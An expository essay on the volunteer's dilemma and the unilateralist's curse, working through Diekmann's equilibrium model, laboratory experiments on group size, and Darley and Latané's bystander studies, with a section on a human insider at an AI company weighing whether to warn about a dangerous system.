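# The volunteer's dilemma and the unilateralist's curse: when one person can act for all

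## Two opposite failures when one person's act is enough

The volunteer's dilemma and the unilateralist's curse are opposite ways a group can fail when any one member can act for everyone. In a volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer would be enough to benefit everyone, but volunteering is a burden and each member would rather someone else did it, so a good act may never happen. In the unilateralist's curse, any member can take a step alone, and each relies on her own estimate of its value. The group then takes harmful steps too often, because the member who most overestimates a step's value is the most likely to take it.

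Suppose the electricity fails across a neighbourhood. The company will send someone as soon as one household phones, and phoning is a small nuisance. Every household assumes that another has already phoned, so nobody does and the power stays off. The entry *Volunteer's Dilemma* in an online dictionary of game theory credits the scenario to the writer William Poundstone.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a variant of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the finding might help people build defences, but it might also help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think it too risky to publish. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

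In both stories, one act is enough. A second phone call wouldn't bring a second repair crew, and a second leak wouldn't reveal anything new. Because people also decide separately, with no vote and nobody in charge, the outcome depends on whoever is most willing to act, even if that person isn't typical of the group. The street stays dark because even its most willing household wasn't willing enough to call. In the other story, the scientist most willing to act was also the most mistaken, if his colleagues were right, and the virus gets out.

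The two failures differ in why people might not act. No household doubts that the call is worth making, and the only reason not to make it is its private cost, meaning the burden on the caller apart from the effect on everyone else. The scientist at the conference bears almost no private cost, and the disagreement is over whether his remark does good or harm. Bostrom and colleagues stress this point. In their model, every agent acts for the common good and is as likely to overestimate the value of acting as to underestimate it, so even a group of perfectly unselfish people would suffer from the curse.

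### Two neighbours and one phone call

Game theory can describe both cases as games, which are situations where the result of each person's choice depends on what the others choose. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a game has players, strategies they can choose from, and payoffs, which are numbers representing how each player values the possible results. Payoffs can reflect guilt or the pleasure of winning as well as money.

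In a two-person version of the street example, neighbours Ann and Ben cannot talk to each other. Having the power back adds 5 to each neighbour's payoff, and making the call subtracts 1 from the caller's. If neither calls, both get 0. The table gives Ann's payoff first and Ben's second.

| | Ben calls | Ben does not call |
|---|---|---|
| Ann calls | 4, 4 | 4, 5 |
| Ann does not call | 5, 4 | 0, 0 |

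A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only her own choice. If both neighbours call, Ann could do better by not calling and getting 5, and if neither calls, she could do better by calling and getting 4, so neither outcome is an equilibrium. The other two cells, in which exactly one neighbour calls, are equilibria.

There are two such equilibria. Ann prefers the one in which Ben calls, Ben prefers the one in which Ann calls, and nothing in the table determines which one they will reach. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an equilibrium is a much weaker prediction when a game has several, because something must then lead all the players to expect the same one. A caretaker whose job is to call the company would be enough, as would a short conversation between Ann and Ben.

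Without anything of that kind, Ann and Ben may end up in a mixed equilibrium, in which each acts with some probability and neither can gain by changing only their own. Here the probability is four in five. If Ben calls four times in five, Ann averages 4 by never calling (she gets 5 on four occasions and nothing on the fifth), and she also gets 4 by always calling. She therefore has no reason to move away from four in five herself, and the same goes for Ben. The probability can represent how unsure each neighbour is about the other, rather than a deliberately random choice.

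This equilibrium is a poor one. One time in twenty-five, neither neighbour calls, and at other times both do and one call is wasted. Each averages 4, which is no more than Ann could have guaranteed herself by always calling. They would do slightly better, averaging 4.05 each, if both called nine times in ten. But that arrangement is not stable, because if Ann could count on Ben to call nine times in ten, she would average 4.5 by never calling.

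### Public goods and free riding

Restored power is a public good, at least for the people on that street. Economists call a good public when it is hard to keep anyone from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a streetlight. If Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting. Sally is then free riding, that is, enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it.

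Free riding is a worse problem in the prisoner's dilemma, another game from the same entry. A radio station costs 150 and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Each is better off not paying, whatever the other does, so the station never gets built. Ann, by contrast, is better off ringing once she is sure that Ben will not, and she holds back only because she hopes he will.

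Free riding does no harm in itself in the power cut. One household rings, the others enjoy the light, and the street could not have done better, since a second call would only have wasted someone's time. The harm comes when everybody tries to free ride at once. Strictly speaking, nobody is then free riding, because nobody has made the call. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* draws that distinction, and it also uses its title phrase more narrowly than some writers do. It excludes the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, while the dictionary of game theory calls the volunteer's dilemma a version of chicken for many players. The choice of label matters little, and the sociologist who named the volunteer's dilemma used the term "free riding".

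The laboratory case differs in all of these respects. The scientists there all want the best result for the world, so in principle publication has the same payoff for all of them, but they don't know what that payoff is. One thinks it is above zero, and the others think it is below. Those who keep quiet want nobody to publish, rather than leaving the job to a colleague.

That changes what a remedy has to achieve. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, studied people who share the same goals, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence and cannot communicate. He proved that if they all follow the best rule they could share, none of them can improve the result by departing from it alone. Once such a group has found the right degree of caution, its members therefore have no motive to abandon it. Ann and Ben do have a motive to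 abandon their best shared rule, because whoever calls bears the cost of calling, while both get the light. Besides knowing the right rule, they need something that makes up for that cost or settles whose turn it is.

### Where the two ideas come from

The worry behind the volunteer's dilemma goes back at least to the eighteenth century, when David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own together, but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. The sociologist Diekmann introduced the game itself in a short article, *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). He offered it as a model of a social trap and connected it with diffusion of responsibility, a term the psychologists Darley and Latané had used in 1968 for people feeling less obliged to act because others could act too. He pointed out that, unlike other traps of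 this sort, his game has no strategy that is best whatever the others do. He thought we could be certain from theory what a rational player should do only if the players could talk freely beforehand.

His definition allows any number of players. In the notation of *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann 1993), if at least one player volunteers, everyone receives a benefit U, and each volunteer gives up K of it. If nobody volunteers, everyone gets zero. U is larger than K. For Ann and Ben, U is 5 and K is 1.

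Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, give the example of a broken traffic signal on a busy road. One call would get it fixed for everyone, and a larger crowd has more people who could make it, but each driver also has more people to leave the call to. According to the summary in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), the theory predicts that in a larger group each person is less likely to act and the good is less likely to be provided at all. Experiments have generally found the effect on individuals but mostly not the effect on the group. One possible reason is that the model assumes everyone would prefer somebody else to act, which isn't true of everyone. In a laboratory experiment, Bergstrom and colleagues let people give up a dollar, or four, to help a group member who had missed out on a bonus. Between 15 and 36 per cent, depending on the cost and on whether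 donors got public credit, behaved as if they wanted to be the one who helped.

The unilateralist's curse is much younger. Armstrong's 2012 report was an addendum to a paper on it that was still in preparation at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas) circulated as a working paper in 2013, and the journal *Social Epistemology* published a revised version in 2016, with the authors in a different order. The name comes from the winner's curse, a problem in auctions. If many bidders each estimate what an item is worth and their estimates are right on average, the highest bidder has probably guessed too high, and she is the one who pays. In the unilateralist's curse, people who want to do good take the place of bidders who want a bargain, and the person with the highest estimate of a step's value decides whether the whole group takes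 it.

Both versions of the paper recommend a principle of conformity, under which people who can act alone should do so less readily, by enough to cancel the curse. One later objection, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, notes that the working paper conceded that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church, and that the published article omitted this example.

### Why an AI employee needs to know which one she is in

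People who worry about the dangers of AI took up the curse early as a reason for restraint. An explanation on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *The Unilateralist's Curse*, draws most of its examples from AI safety work and from building a community around it. The volunteer's dilemma also applies to these people, but it gives them a reason to act.

An insider at an AI company has seen test results suggesting that a system due for release is dangerous. Ten colleagues have seen them too, and any one of them could tell a regulator or a journalist, but none has. If all eleven agree that someone should give the warning, and each is waiting for someone with less to lose, they face a volunteer's dilemma, like the street in the power cut, and she should give the warning herself. If her colleagues have thought about it and concluded that disclosure would do more harm than good, perhaps because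 the details would show others how to misuse the system, she may face the unilateralist's curse, like the scientist at the conference, and she should hold back.

The two cases can look identical to an insider, because she sees only ten people saying nothing. In the power cut, the neighbours' silence carries no information about whether calling is a good idea. In the laboratory, her colleagues' silence is evidence against publishing, since each of them has considered the question and decided no. If she misreads the silence, she may defer to colleagues who are merely frightened and become one more person waiting, or she may override colleagues who had good reasons and make the error that the unilateralist's curse predicts.

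Her situation also differs from the simple version of the volunteer's dilemma. Ann would rather make the call than go without the light, so she will ring if she has to. An insider may lose her career over a warning whose benefits go almost entirely to strangers. If she considered only her own interests, she would stay silent even if she knew that nobody else would speak. She faces a volunteer's dilemma only if she cares enough about those strangers to speak when nobody else will.

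Bostrom and colleagues recognized that whistleblowing was a difficult case for their argument. Their example was Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most people with clearance to read the papers presumably thought that leaking them would do no good, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the imagined vote could include outsiders, and that where other pressures already discourage people from acting alone, more conformity would worsen the existing bias. The second reply matters more for an AI company. Ellsberg's silent peers may have disagreed with him, but they also risked their careers and liberty, so he could not have known from their silence alone whether disagreement or fear was keeping them quiet.

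## The volunteer's dilemma: why more potential helpers can mean less help

When Ann and Ben were the only people who could report the power cut, each called four times in five, so there was a 4 per cent chance that neither did. If eight more households lose power, ten people could call. If they all behave as the theory predicts, the chance that nobody calls rises to almost 17 per cent. The economist Mancur Olson conjectured in 1965 that larger groups would be worse at providing shared benefits. Goldlücke and Tröger (2023), in *The Multiple-Volunteers Principle for Assigning Unpleasant and Pleasant Tasks*, credit Diekmann with proving this for the volunteer's dilemma in the case where the players know one another's costs and benefits.

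### The equilibrium step by step

In Diekmann's model, N players decide at the same time whether to volunteer. He wrote U for the benefit to everyone and K for each volunteer's cost, but later papers often use b and c, with c smaller than b.

Suppose every player abstains with the same probability, q. A player who volunteers gets b − c for certain. A player who abstains gets b if at least one of the other N − 1 players volunteers, and nothing if they all abstain, which happens with probability q^(N−1). Abstaining is therefore worth b × (1 − q^(N−1)) on average.

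In a mixed equilibrium the two choices must be worth the same. If volunteering were worth more, everybody would volunteer, and each player would then do better by leaving it to the rest. If abstaining were worth more, nobody would volunteer, and any one player would then do better by stepping in. So:

b − c = b × (1 − q^(N−1))

q^(N−1) = c/b

q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

All N players abstain with probability q^N, which is (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

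The second of these lines shows why adding players doesn't help. Its left side is the probability that nobody else acts, leaving the outcome to a player's own choice. In equilibrium this probability equals c/b, however many players there are. If a call costs a fifth of what the light is worth, a household will call only when there is at least a one-in-five chance that nobody else will. Nine neighbours would easily push that chance below one in five if each called as often as Ben did, so in equilibrium each calls much less often. The group fails when a player and all the others abstain, which has probability c/b times q. As the group grows, q gets closer to 1, and the chance of failure rises towards c/b.

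With c/b at 0.2, as for Ann and Ben, the formulas give these results.

| Players | Each volunteers | Nobody volunteers | Average number of volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4.0% | 1.60 |
| 5 | 33.1% | 13.4% | 1.66 |
| 10 | 16.4% | 16.7% | 1.64 |
| 100 | 1.6% | 19.7% | 1.61 |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody will help approaches 20 per cent. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) applies the model to people who might stop to rescue the injured, and gives the same limit in general form. As the group becomes very large, the chance that someone helps approaches 1 minus the ratio of cost to benefit.

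The last column shows, a little surprisingly, that a street of a hundred households produces as many calls on average as a street of two. But the number of calls varies more on the larger street. Two households that each call 80 per cent of the time will usually produce one or two calls, while a hundred that each call 1.6 per cent of the time will sometimes produce three or four and sometimes none.

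The cost of volunteering matters more than the number of players in this model. If volunteering costs four-fifths of the benefit, even a pair fails 64 per cent of the time, and ten players fail 78 per cent of the time. Extra players raise the failure rate by the largest proportion when the cost is low, because a small group would almost always have succeeded.

### What would be best for the group

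Ann weighs the cost of a call against her own benefit from it, although her call would restore the power to all ten households. Suppose that the households could agree in advance on how often each should call, but not on who should do it. One more call costs c and, in the decisive case, brings b to each of the N players. The best common rate makes the two sides equal:

c = N × b × q^(N−1)

For ten households, this lowers the probability of the decisive case from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. Each household calls 35 per cent of the time instead of 16 per cent, and the chance that nobody calls is only about 1.3 per cent. The households then make three or four calls in an average power cut. The extra calls are wasteful, but a household loses only 1 by making an unnecessary call, whereas all ten lose 5 each if nobody calls. Each household's average payoff is 4.58 under this rule, against 4 in the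 mixed equilibrium.

Diekmann considered whether players might reach such a rule through "superrationality", the idea that people in identical positions who reason alike will make the same choice, so each should choose whatever would be best if all chose it. He thought this might resolve the dilemma but noted that the result is not an equilibrium. If a household trusts the other nine to follow the rule and never calls, it faces only a 2 per cent chance of darkness and averages 4.9, more than it would get by following the rule.

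The street would do better still if exactly one household called. Nine would get 5 and one would get 4, an average of 4.9, with no failures and no wasted calls. As with two neighbours, any such outcome is an equilibrium, but now there are ten, one for each possible caller. If Ann can argue that Ben should call, Ben can use the same argument to conclude that Ann should. Diekmann observes that players usually cannot reach these equilibria without some way to coordinate. A theory of rational play that must give the same answer however the players are numbered has to select the mixed equilibrium, the only one in which all players use the same strategy.

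That argument depends on the players being interchangeable. On a real street, one person may already have the company's number, another may be known for making this sort of call, and a third may have a baby to keep warm.

### When volunteering costs some people less

Although differences of this kind ought to help, in the mixed equilibrium they make the player with the lower cost less likely than the other to call. Ann is willing to mix only if Ben abstains with probability c/b, where c is Ann's cost and b is the benefit. Ben's chance of abstaining therefore depends on Ann's cost, and hers depends on his. If the benefit is 100 and calling costs one player 20 and the other 80, the first should abstain 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent. Diekmann called this "a very paradoxical result". He imagined three people, only one of whom can swim, watching someone drown. In the mixed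 equilibrium, the non-swimmers should be the ones to jump in.

He tested the prediction on 328 students recruited in the University of Mannheim cafeteria. Each made one decision for money, and he analysed the 301 who showed that they understood the payoffs. With costs of 20 and 80, 16 per cent of the low-cost players and 93 per cent of the high-cost players abstained, almost the reverse of the prediction. This result is much closer to the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people who cannot talk will settle on whichever outcome stands out, which here is the one where the person with the lowest cost acts.

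The clue did little for reliability. Diekmann did not match his students with partners, but at the rates he observed, both members of a pair would abstain about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent in the mixed equilibrium. The right person volunteered more often, but a sixth of the people in that position still held back.

A slight cost advantage had no visible effect in a larger group. In groups of five where one player's cost was 40 and everyone else's was 50, 70 per cent of the lower-cost players abstained, compared with 72 per cent of players in groups where everyone's cost was 50. Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues later re-examined Diekmann's conjecture in theory and by experiment in *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, and found that the player with the lowest cost is not necessarily the one who volunteers.

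People often know only their own cost of volunteering. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Welfare in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed players' payoffs in such a game, whereas earlier work had looked only at whether someone volunteers. The probability of success can rise or fall as the group grows, but the average payoff per person always rises. A larger group is more likely to include someone whose cost is very low, and everyone's expected payoff approaches that of a person with the lowest possible cost as the group grows. If that cost is close to zero, a very large group loses almost nothing to free riding. Diekmann's result is most pessimistic when everyone faces the same substantial cost and knows it.

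### Waiting for someone else to move first

So far each household has had one chance to decide. In practice Ann can look out of the window after an hour, see that the street is still dark, and call then. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984) and Weesie (1993) studied such games, in which each player waits, hoping that another will act first.

Suppose all households are alike, and each loses 1 by calling and 0.5 for every hour of darkness. Ann will keep waiting only if the chance of being spared the call makes up for the darkness. Waiting an hour loses her 0.5 and being spared the call saves her 1, so the other households together must be calling at a rate of one call every two hours. With two households, Ben and Ann each call at that rate, and the first call comes after one hour on average. With ten, the nine households other than Ann together call at the rate Ben did alone, and the first call takes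 1.8 hours on average. In a very large group, it would take about two hours.

In this version someone always calls eventually, so help comes late instead of never. But on average each household is no better off than if it had called as soon as the lights went out, because the harm from waiting in the dark cancels out the benefit of sometimes leaving the call to someone else. And if help is useless after a certain time, a long enough delay is as bad as no call at all.

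Differences between people also affect who volunteers and when. In Weesie's 1993 model, everyone knows everyone's costs, and the best-placed player acts at once. In Bliss and Nalebuff's game, each player knows only her own cost, and the longer she waits, the clearer it becomes to the others that her cost is not very low. Goldlücke and Tröger note that the first to move is often the person with the lowest cost, which cannot be ensured when everyone chooses once and at the same time. The first to move may also be the person who finds waiting hardest, and the group may lose a great deal before anyone moves. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) compared games with and without waiting, and with and without knowledge of others' costs. When players were uncertain enough about one another's costs, a larger group could be more likely to get a volunteer.

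In experiments, people often volunteer late. Babcock and colleagues (2017) gave groups of three people two minutes in which any one of them could make an investment that benefited all three. Someone invested in about 84 per cent of groups, more than the mixed equilibrium predicts, but in roughly two-thirds of those groups the investment came at the last moment. By contrast, Otsubo and Rapoport (2008) found that people in groups of nine volunteered earlier than theory predicted. Both accounts come from *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), whose own experiment used simultaneous choices.

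### When volunteers share the cost

A second call to the electricity company doesn't save the first caller any effort, but in other cases each additional volunteer reduces the burden on the rest. Weesie and Franzen (1998) modelled this by letting the volunteers split a fixed cost equally. People volunteer more often under this rule, but each person is still less likely to volunteer in a larger group, and larger groups still provide too little help.

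Amir, Machowska and Tian (2025), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, assumed that the cost falls much faster. They set the benefit at 1 and the cost to each of k volunteers at c^k. If the cost to a lone volunteer is 0.2, the cost to each is 0.04 with two volunteers and 0.008 with three. One of their examples is whistleblowing in a company, where additional witnesses make each account more credible and reprisals harder to carry out.

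The next table gives the probability that nobody volunteers in the mixed equilibrium under each of the three rules, assuming a lone volunteer's cost is a fifth of the benefit.

| Players | Each pays in full | Volunteers split the cost | Cost falls as c^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 1.2% | 0.23% |
| 5 | 13.4% | 4.4% | 0.20% |
| 10 | 16.7% | 5.7% | 0.11% |

Splitting the cost makes failure rarer, but failure still becomes more common as the group grows. Under the third rule, ten players fail less often than two. Amir and colleagues prove that this reversal requires a low initial cost. When a lone volunteer's cost is close to the benefit, adding players makes success less likely even with their formula.

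Their assumption is demanding. With c at 0.2, a second volunteer cuts the first one's cost by four-fifths, and the two together bear less than half of what one would have borne alone. That might be true of reprisals, if a company can dismiss one complainant but not five, but it would not be true of a cost that each volunteer incurs regardless, such as her own legal bill. The model also assumes that everyone chooses at once. A person who speaks first and has already lost her job gains much less from colleagues who join her a month later.

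### Laboratory tests of group size

Experiments mostly bear out what the theory predicts for individuals in larger groups and contradict what it predicts for the groups themselves.

*Group Size and One-Shot Collective Action* (Franzen, 1995) compared four games, each played only once. Group size made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or in chicken, but larger groups cooperated less in the volunteer's dilemma. The 203 participants answered a questionnaire, each with between 1 and 100 co-players, across eight group sizes. Volunteering fell overall, though not with every increase in group size, and it stayed above the equilibrium rate. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) reports that every group larger than nine had at least one volunteer. Later accounts disagree about whether participants were paid. Kopányi-Peuker describes payments after the experiment, while Bergstrom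 and colleagues list it among studies with hypothetical payments.

In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) paid their participants and had them play the game 20 times, in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12, so they had a chance to learn. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But the share of groups with no volunteer fell as groups got larger, while the theory predicts that it should rise.

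Kopányi-Peuker tested much larger groups. She linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia and had 648 people each make one decision in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. If anyone volunteered, everyone in the group received 10 euros. Volunteering cost 5 euros in some groups and 8 in others. The theoretical columns below come from the formulas above.

| Group size | Cost | Volunteers, theory | Volunteers, observed | Groups that succeed, theory | Groups that succeeded |
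|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | €5 | 29% | 31% | 65% | 67% of 33 |
| 3 | €8 | 11% | 20% | 28% | 41% of 32 |
| 15 | €5 | 5% | 20% | 52% | all 6 |
| 15 | €8 | 2% | 11% | 21% | all 6 |
| 39 | €5 | 2% | 23% | 51% | the only one |
| 39 | €8 | 1% | 23% | 20% | the only one |
| 103 | €5 | 1% | 21% | 50% | the only one |
| 92 | €8 | 0.2% | 18% | 20% | the only one |

The theory predicts the first row well but the lower rows badly. Beyond groups of three, the rate of volunteering does not decline steadily, and in the largest groups about a fifth of people volunteered, when the theory predicted one in a hundred or fewer.

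Every large group had a volunteer, but this is limited evidence because there was only one group of each of the largest sizes at each cost. The groups of 15 with the higher cost were also lucky. If 11 per cent of people volunteer, about one such group in six should have no volunteer, but all six had at least one. The individual rates are better evidence because they rest on hundreds of separate decisions. If a fifth of people volunteer, a group of 39 will almost never lack a volunteer.

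The extra volunteering wasted some money, but not much. In the group of 103, about 22 people paid 5 euros each when one payment would have been enough. The group still earned 90 per cent of the maximum possible, and nearly 1.8 times what it would have earned in the mixed equilibrium.

In the table, most groups of three got nothing when volunteering cost 8 of the 10 euros. These were the only groups in which the higher cost clearly reduced volunteering.

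Small groups also did poorly in an experiment by Healy and Pate (2018), as Guha reports it. With the cost of volunteering at a quarter of the benefit, 51 per cent of people volunteered in pairs and 26 per cent in groups of six, compared with equilibrium rates of 75 and 24 per cent. At the observed rates, nobody would volunteer in 24 per cent of pairs, where the theory predicts 6 per cent, but in only 17 per cent of groups of six. So people do not always volunteer more than the theory predicts.

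### Why large groups beat the prediction

Diekmann's result requires volunteering to become extremely rare in large groups. If volunteering costs a fifth of the benefit, each member of a group of 100 can volunteer only 1.6 per cent of the time. If something else, such as habit or a misreading of the instructions, keeps the rate at 5 per cent, the group will have no volunteer less than 1 per cent of the time. Everyone else could respond by never volunteering, but this would make little difference because they were expected to volunteer so rarely anyway.

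Goeree and colleagues formalize this with quantal response equilibrium, a version of Nash equilibrium in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes the worse one, and everyone takes others' errors into account. These errors tend to pull the rate of volunteering towards 50%. This raises the very low rates that the theory predicts for large groups and lowers the very high rates it predicts for small groups when volunteers give up little. Both effects appear in Healy and Pate's data, although the effect in the groups of six is small.

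Noise is probably only part of the explanation, because people also differ in lasting ways. Goeree and colleagues found large differences in how often individuals volunteered. According to Guha, the larger groups in that study usually included some people who always volunteered and others who never did.

In an experiment by Bergstrom and colleagues, helping an unlucky group member cost either one dollar or four. Some people wanted to be the one who helped. Others preferred that someone else do it but would step in if nobody did. Diekmann's model describes this second group, which made up only an estimated 15 to 38 per cent of participants, depending on the cost and on whether donors got public credit. Another group, about a fifth of participants when helping cost one dollar and about two-fifths when it cost four, would not help even when nobody else could.

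Guha offers a different reason for reliable volunteering, which is that some people judge an option by its worst possible outcome. Abstaining could leave them with nothing, while volunteering guarantees them b − c, so they volunteer whatever they expect others to do. A large enough group will contain at least one such person. This explanation fits fairly well with the answers Kopányi-Peuker's volunteers gave afterwards. They agreed more strongly that they had wanted to secure some earnings for themselves than that they had wanted to make everybody better off. The explanation's weakness is that it could fit most results, because the studies Guha cites put the share of such people anywhere from about 5 to about 60 per cent, depending on who took part.

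Training may also matter. In Kopányi-Peuker's experiment, economics students volunteered less than others, and the difference between the two cities largely disappeared once she controlled for field of study. She also suggests that her participants, who played only once, might have volunteered less with practice. That may be true of individuals, but Goeree and colleagues' groups had 20 rounds to learn, and the larger groups still failed less often than the smaller ones.

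None of these experiments tested whether people would volunteer when they faced a frightening loss. Participants could lose a few euros they had just been given, and volunteers still made a net gain. The steep rise in refusals between a cost of one dollar and a cost of four suggests that one shouldn't assume a fifth of any large group will come forward when volunteers have much more to lose.

### The dilemma as an account of bystanders

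Guha describes two papers in which the economist Campos-Mercade uses the volunteer's dilemma to study how bystanders behave. One adds people who would never help, even if alone. He calls them "immoral types", and he calls the dilemma's ordinary players, who would help if nobody else could, "moral types".

Adding such people changes how a crowd compares with a lone witness. In Diekmann's model a lone player always volunteers, because b is larger than c, so adding players can only make help less likely. Now suppose that 30 per cent of people would never help, and that for the rest the cost is again a fifth of the benefit. A lone witness then fails to help 30 per cent of the time. With two witnesses, a moral one faces a 30 per cent chance that the other is immoral. Acting is worthwhile when the chance that nobody else will help is above 20 per cent, so she always helps, and the victim goes without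 help only when both are immoral, which happens 9 per cent of the time. As more witnesses arrive, the moral ones begin to leave it to each other, and the failure rate rises to 13.4 per cent with five and 16.7 per cent with ten, exactly as in the original model. It never goes above 20 per cent, so here any crowd is better than a single witness, though two witnesses are better than five or ten.

The answer changes if only 10 per cent of people are immoral types. A lone witness then fails to help 10 per cent of the time, and a group of five fails more often. A crowd is thus safer than one person when the share of people who would never help is larger than the ratio of cost to benefit for those who might.

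In Campos-Mercade's other paper, people can choose how soon to help. In a larger group, each person is less likely to help and slower to do so, but the victim is more likely to get help from someone.

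## Bystanders and late warnings: what people do when others could act

In laboratory games, players know exactly what a volunteer gives up and what the group gains, and they don't have to work out whether anything is wrong. In the 1960s, psychologists began staging emergencies in which people had to judge that for themselves. They found that a person is less likely to help when others who could help are present. The volunteer's dilemma explains part of this finding, now known as the bystander effect.

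### A seizure over the intercom

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, told students at New York University that they would discuss the problems of college life over an intercom, each alone in a small room to keep the talk anonymous. Each discussion had only one real student, and the other voices were recordings. Only one microphone worked at a time, for about two minutes. One recorded participant mentioned, with embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. On his second turn he began to stammer, begged for help, choked and went quiet.

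The experimenters varied how many other people each student believed could hear the seizure. The table covers the main comparison, in which all the students were women.

| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported before the victim's microphone cut out | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

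When the experiment stopped after six minutes, every student who thought she was the only listener had gone for help, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought four others were also listening.

These percentages are for individual students, but the victim needs only one person to help. If each of n listeners decides independently and helps with probability P, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)^n. Darley and Latané used this formula to construct imaginary groups from their data. With the table's percentages, it gives an 85 per cent chance of help by the end of the seizure with one listener, 86 per cent with two and 84 per cent with five. The chance barely changes because having more listeners almost entirely offsets each one's lower probability of helping.

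The larger group made help less likely early on. By 45 seconds, about half of the students who thought they were the only listener had gone for help, but none of those who thought four others were listening had. By the formula, the chance that at least one person in a group of five would help within six minutes is above 99 per cent.

The students delayed, as households do in the waiting game, but their timing was different. A household is as likely to call in the second hour as in the first, whereas 95 per cent of the students who reported the seizure did so in the first half of the time available. Nobody who was still silent three minutes after the seizure ever reported it. Darley and Latané thought that a longer experiment would have added few reports.

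The researchers also doubted that the silent students had chosen to leave the job to others. Many of these students had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked whether the victim was all right. The researchers thought they were still undecided, torn between guilt at leaving him and fear of overreacting or spoiling the experiment. Students who believed that others were listening said afterwards that this had not affected what they did. The volunteer's dilemma may therefore fit their behaviour without describing any reasoning they were aware of.

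In one variation of Darley and Latané's seizure experiment, five women heard the other listener say that he was a premedical student who sometimes worked in a hospital emergency ward. They could have left the matter to him, but all five reported the seizure. This is a very small sample. Darley and Latané suggest that his training gave him no special responsibility, because anyone can walk down a corridor and find the experimenter.

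The main groups were small too. Of the 65 students, 20 later ticked a box saying they had thought the seizure might be fake. But the students' remarks into microphones they believed were off suggest that most took it seriously.

### Smoke in the waiting room

Latané and Darley's other founding experiment, *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), let participants see one another as smoke entered the room. According to the online essay *Bystander Apathy*, 75 per cent of people who were alone left to report it. When three real participants sat together, somebody reported it in only 38 per cent of groups. Among participants who each sat with two people working for the experimenters, who ignored the smoke, 10 per cent reported it. An online textbook from CNM says that somebody reported the smoke in three of the eight groups of real participants, and that in the other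 five nobody did even after it had filled the room.

The 38 per cent figure is for whole groups, and the other two are for individuals. If three people had each been as likely to act as a person alone, and had decided independently, somebody would have reported the smoke 98 per cent of the time. On the same assumption of independence, a group rate of 38 per cent corresponds to an individual rate of only about 15 per cent. Unlike in the seizure experiment, the group did much worse than one person alone, even though the people who failed to act were in the room with the smoke themselves.

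Free riding cannot easily explain what happened with the confederates. The participant could see that neither of them was getting up, which in a volunteer's dilemma is a nearly decisive reason to go to the door.

### Three reasons for holding back

Latané and Darley proposed that a bystander must complete a series of steps before helping. As EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* summarises them, she must notice the event, interpret it as an emergency and decide that it is her responsibility to act. Other people can interfere at more than one of these steps. *Defending Others Online*, an article about bystanders to online hate speech, distinguishes diffusion of responsibility, fear of others' judgement and a misreading of others' inaction.

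Diffusion of responsibility is the explanation for bystanders' inaction that matches the volunteer's dilemma. The bystander knows the victim needs help and wants him to get it, but somebody else could help or may already be helping. She would act if she learned that nobody else would.

Darley and Latané added that witnesses also share the blame, which can make helping worth less to each person in a larger group. Suppose a witness loses 1 by going for help and gains only relief from guilt, worth 5 if she is the only witness. If ten witnesses share that guilt equally, her share is 0.5, so she wouldn't go even if she knew that none of the other nine would.

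Pluralistic ignorance differs in that each person takes the others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. For example, three office workers notice a faint smell of burning, and each would put the chance of a fire at 30 per cent if she were alone. On a common scale, the trouble and embarrassment of reporting the smell count as 1, and the benefit of reporting a real fire counts as 10. A worker on her own would report it, because the expected benefit is 3 (0.3 × 10). But each sees the other two typing calmly and wrongly concludes that they have noticed nothing worrying, when they are calm for the same reason she is. She lowers her estimate to 2 per cent, which reduces the expected benefit to 0.2, so nobody reports the smell.

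These workers need to find out what their colleagues privately think, and asking "Can you smell that?" might be enough. Halving the cost of a report would not help them, since 0.5 is still more than 0.2. A rule about whose job it is to report fires would not help either if the person with that job believed there was no fire. Telling Ann that none of her neighbours will phone the electricity company gives her a reason to phone, but telling an office worker that her colleagues won't report the smell only makes her surer that nothing is wrong.

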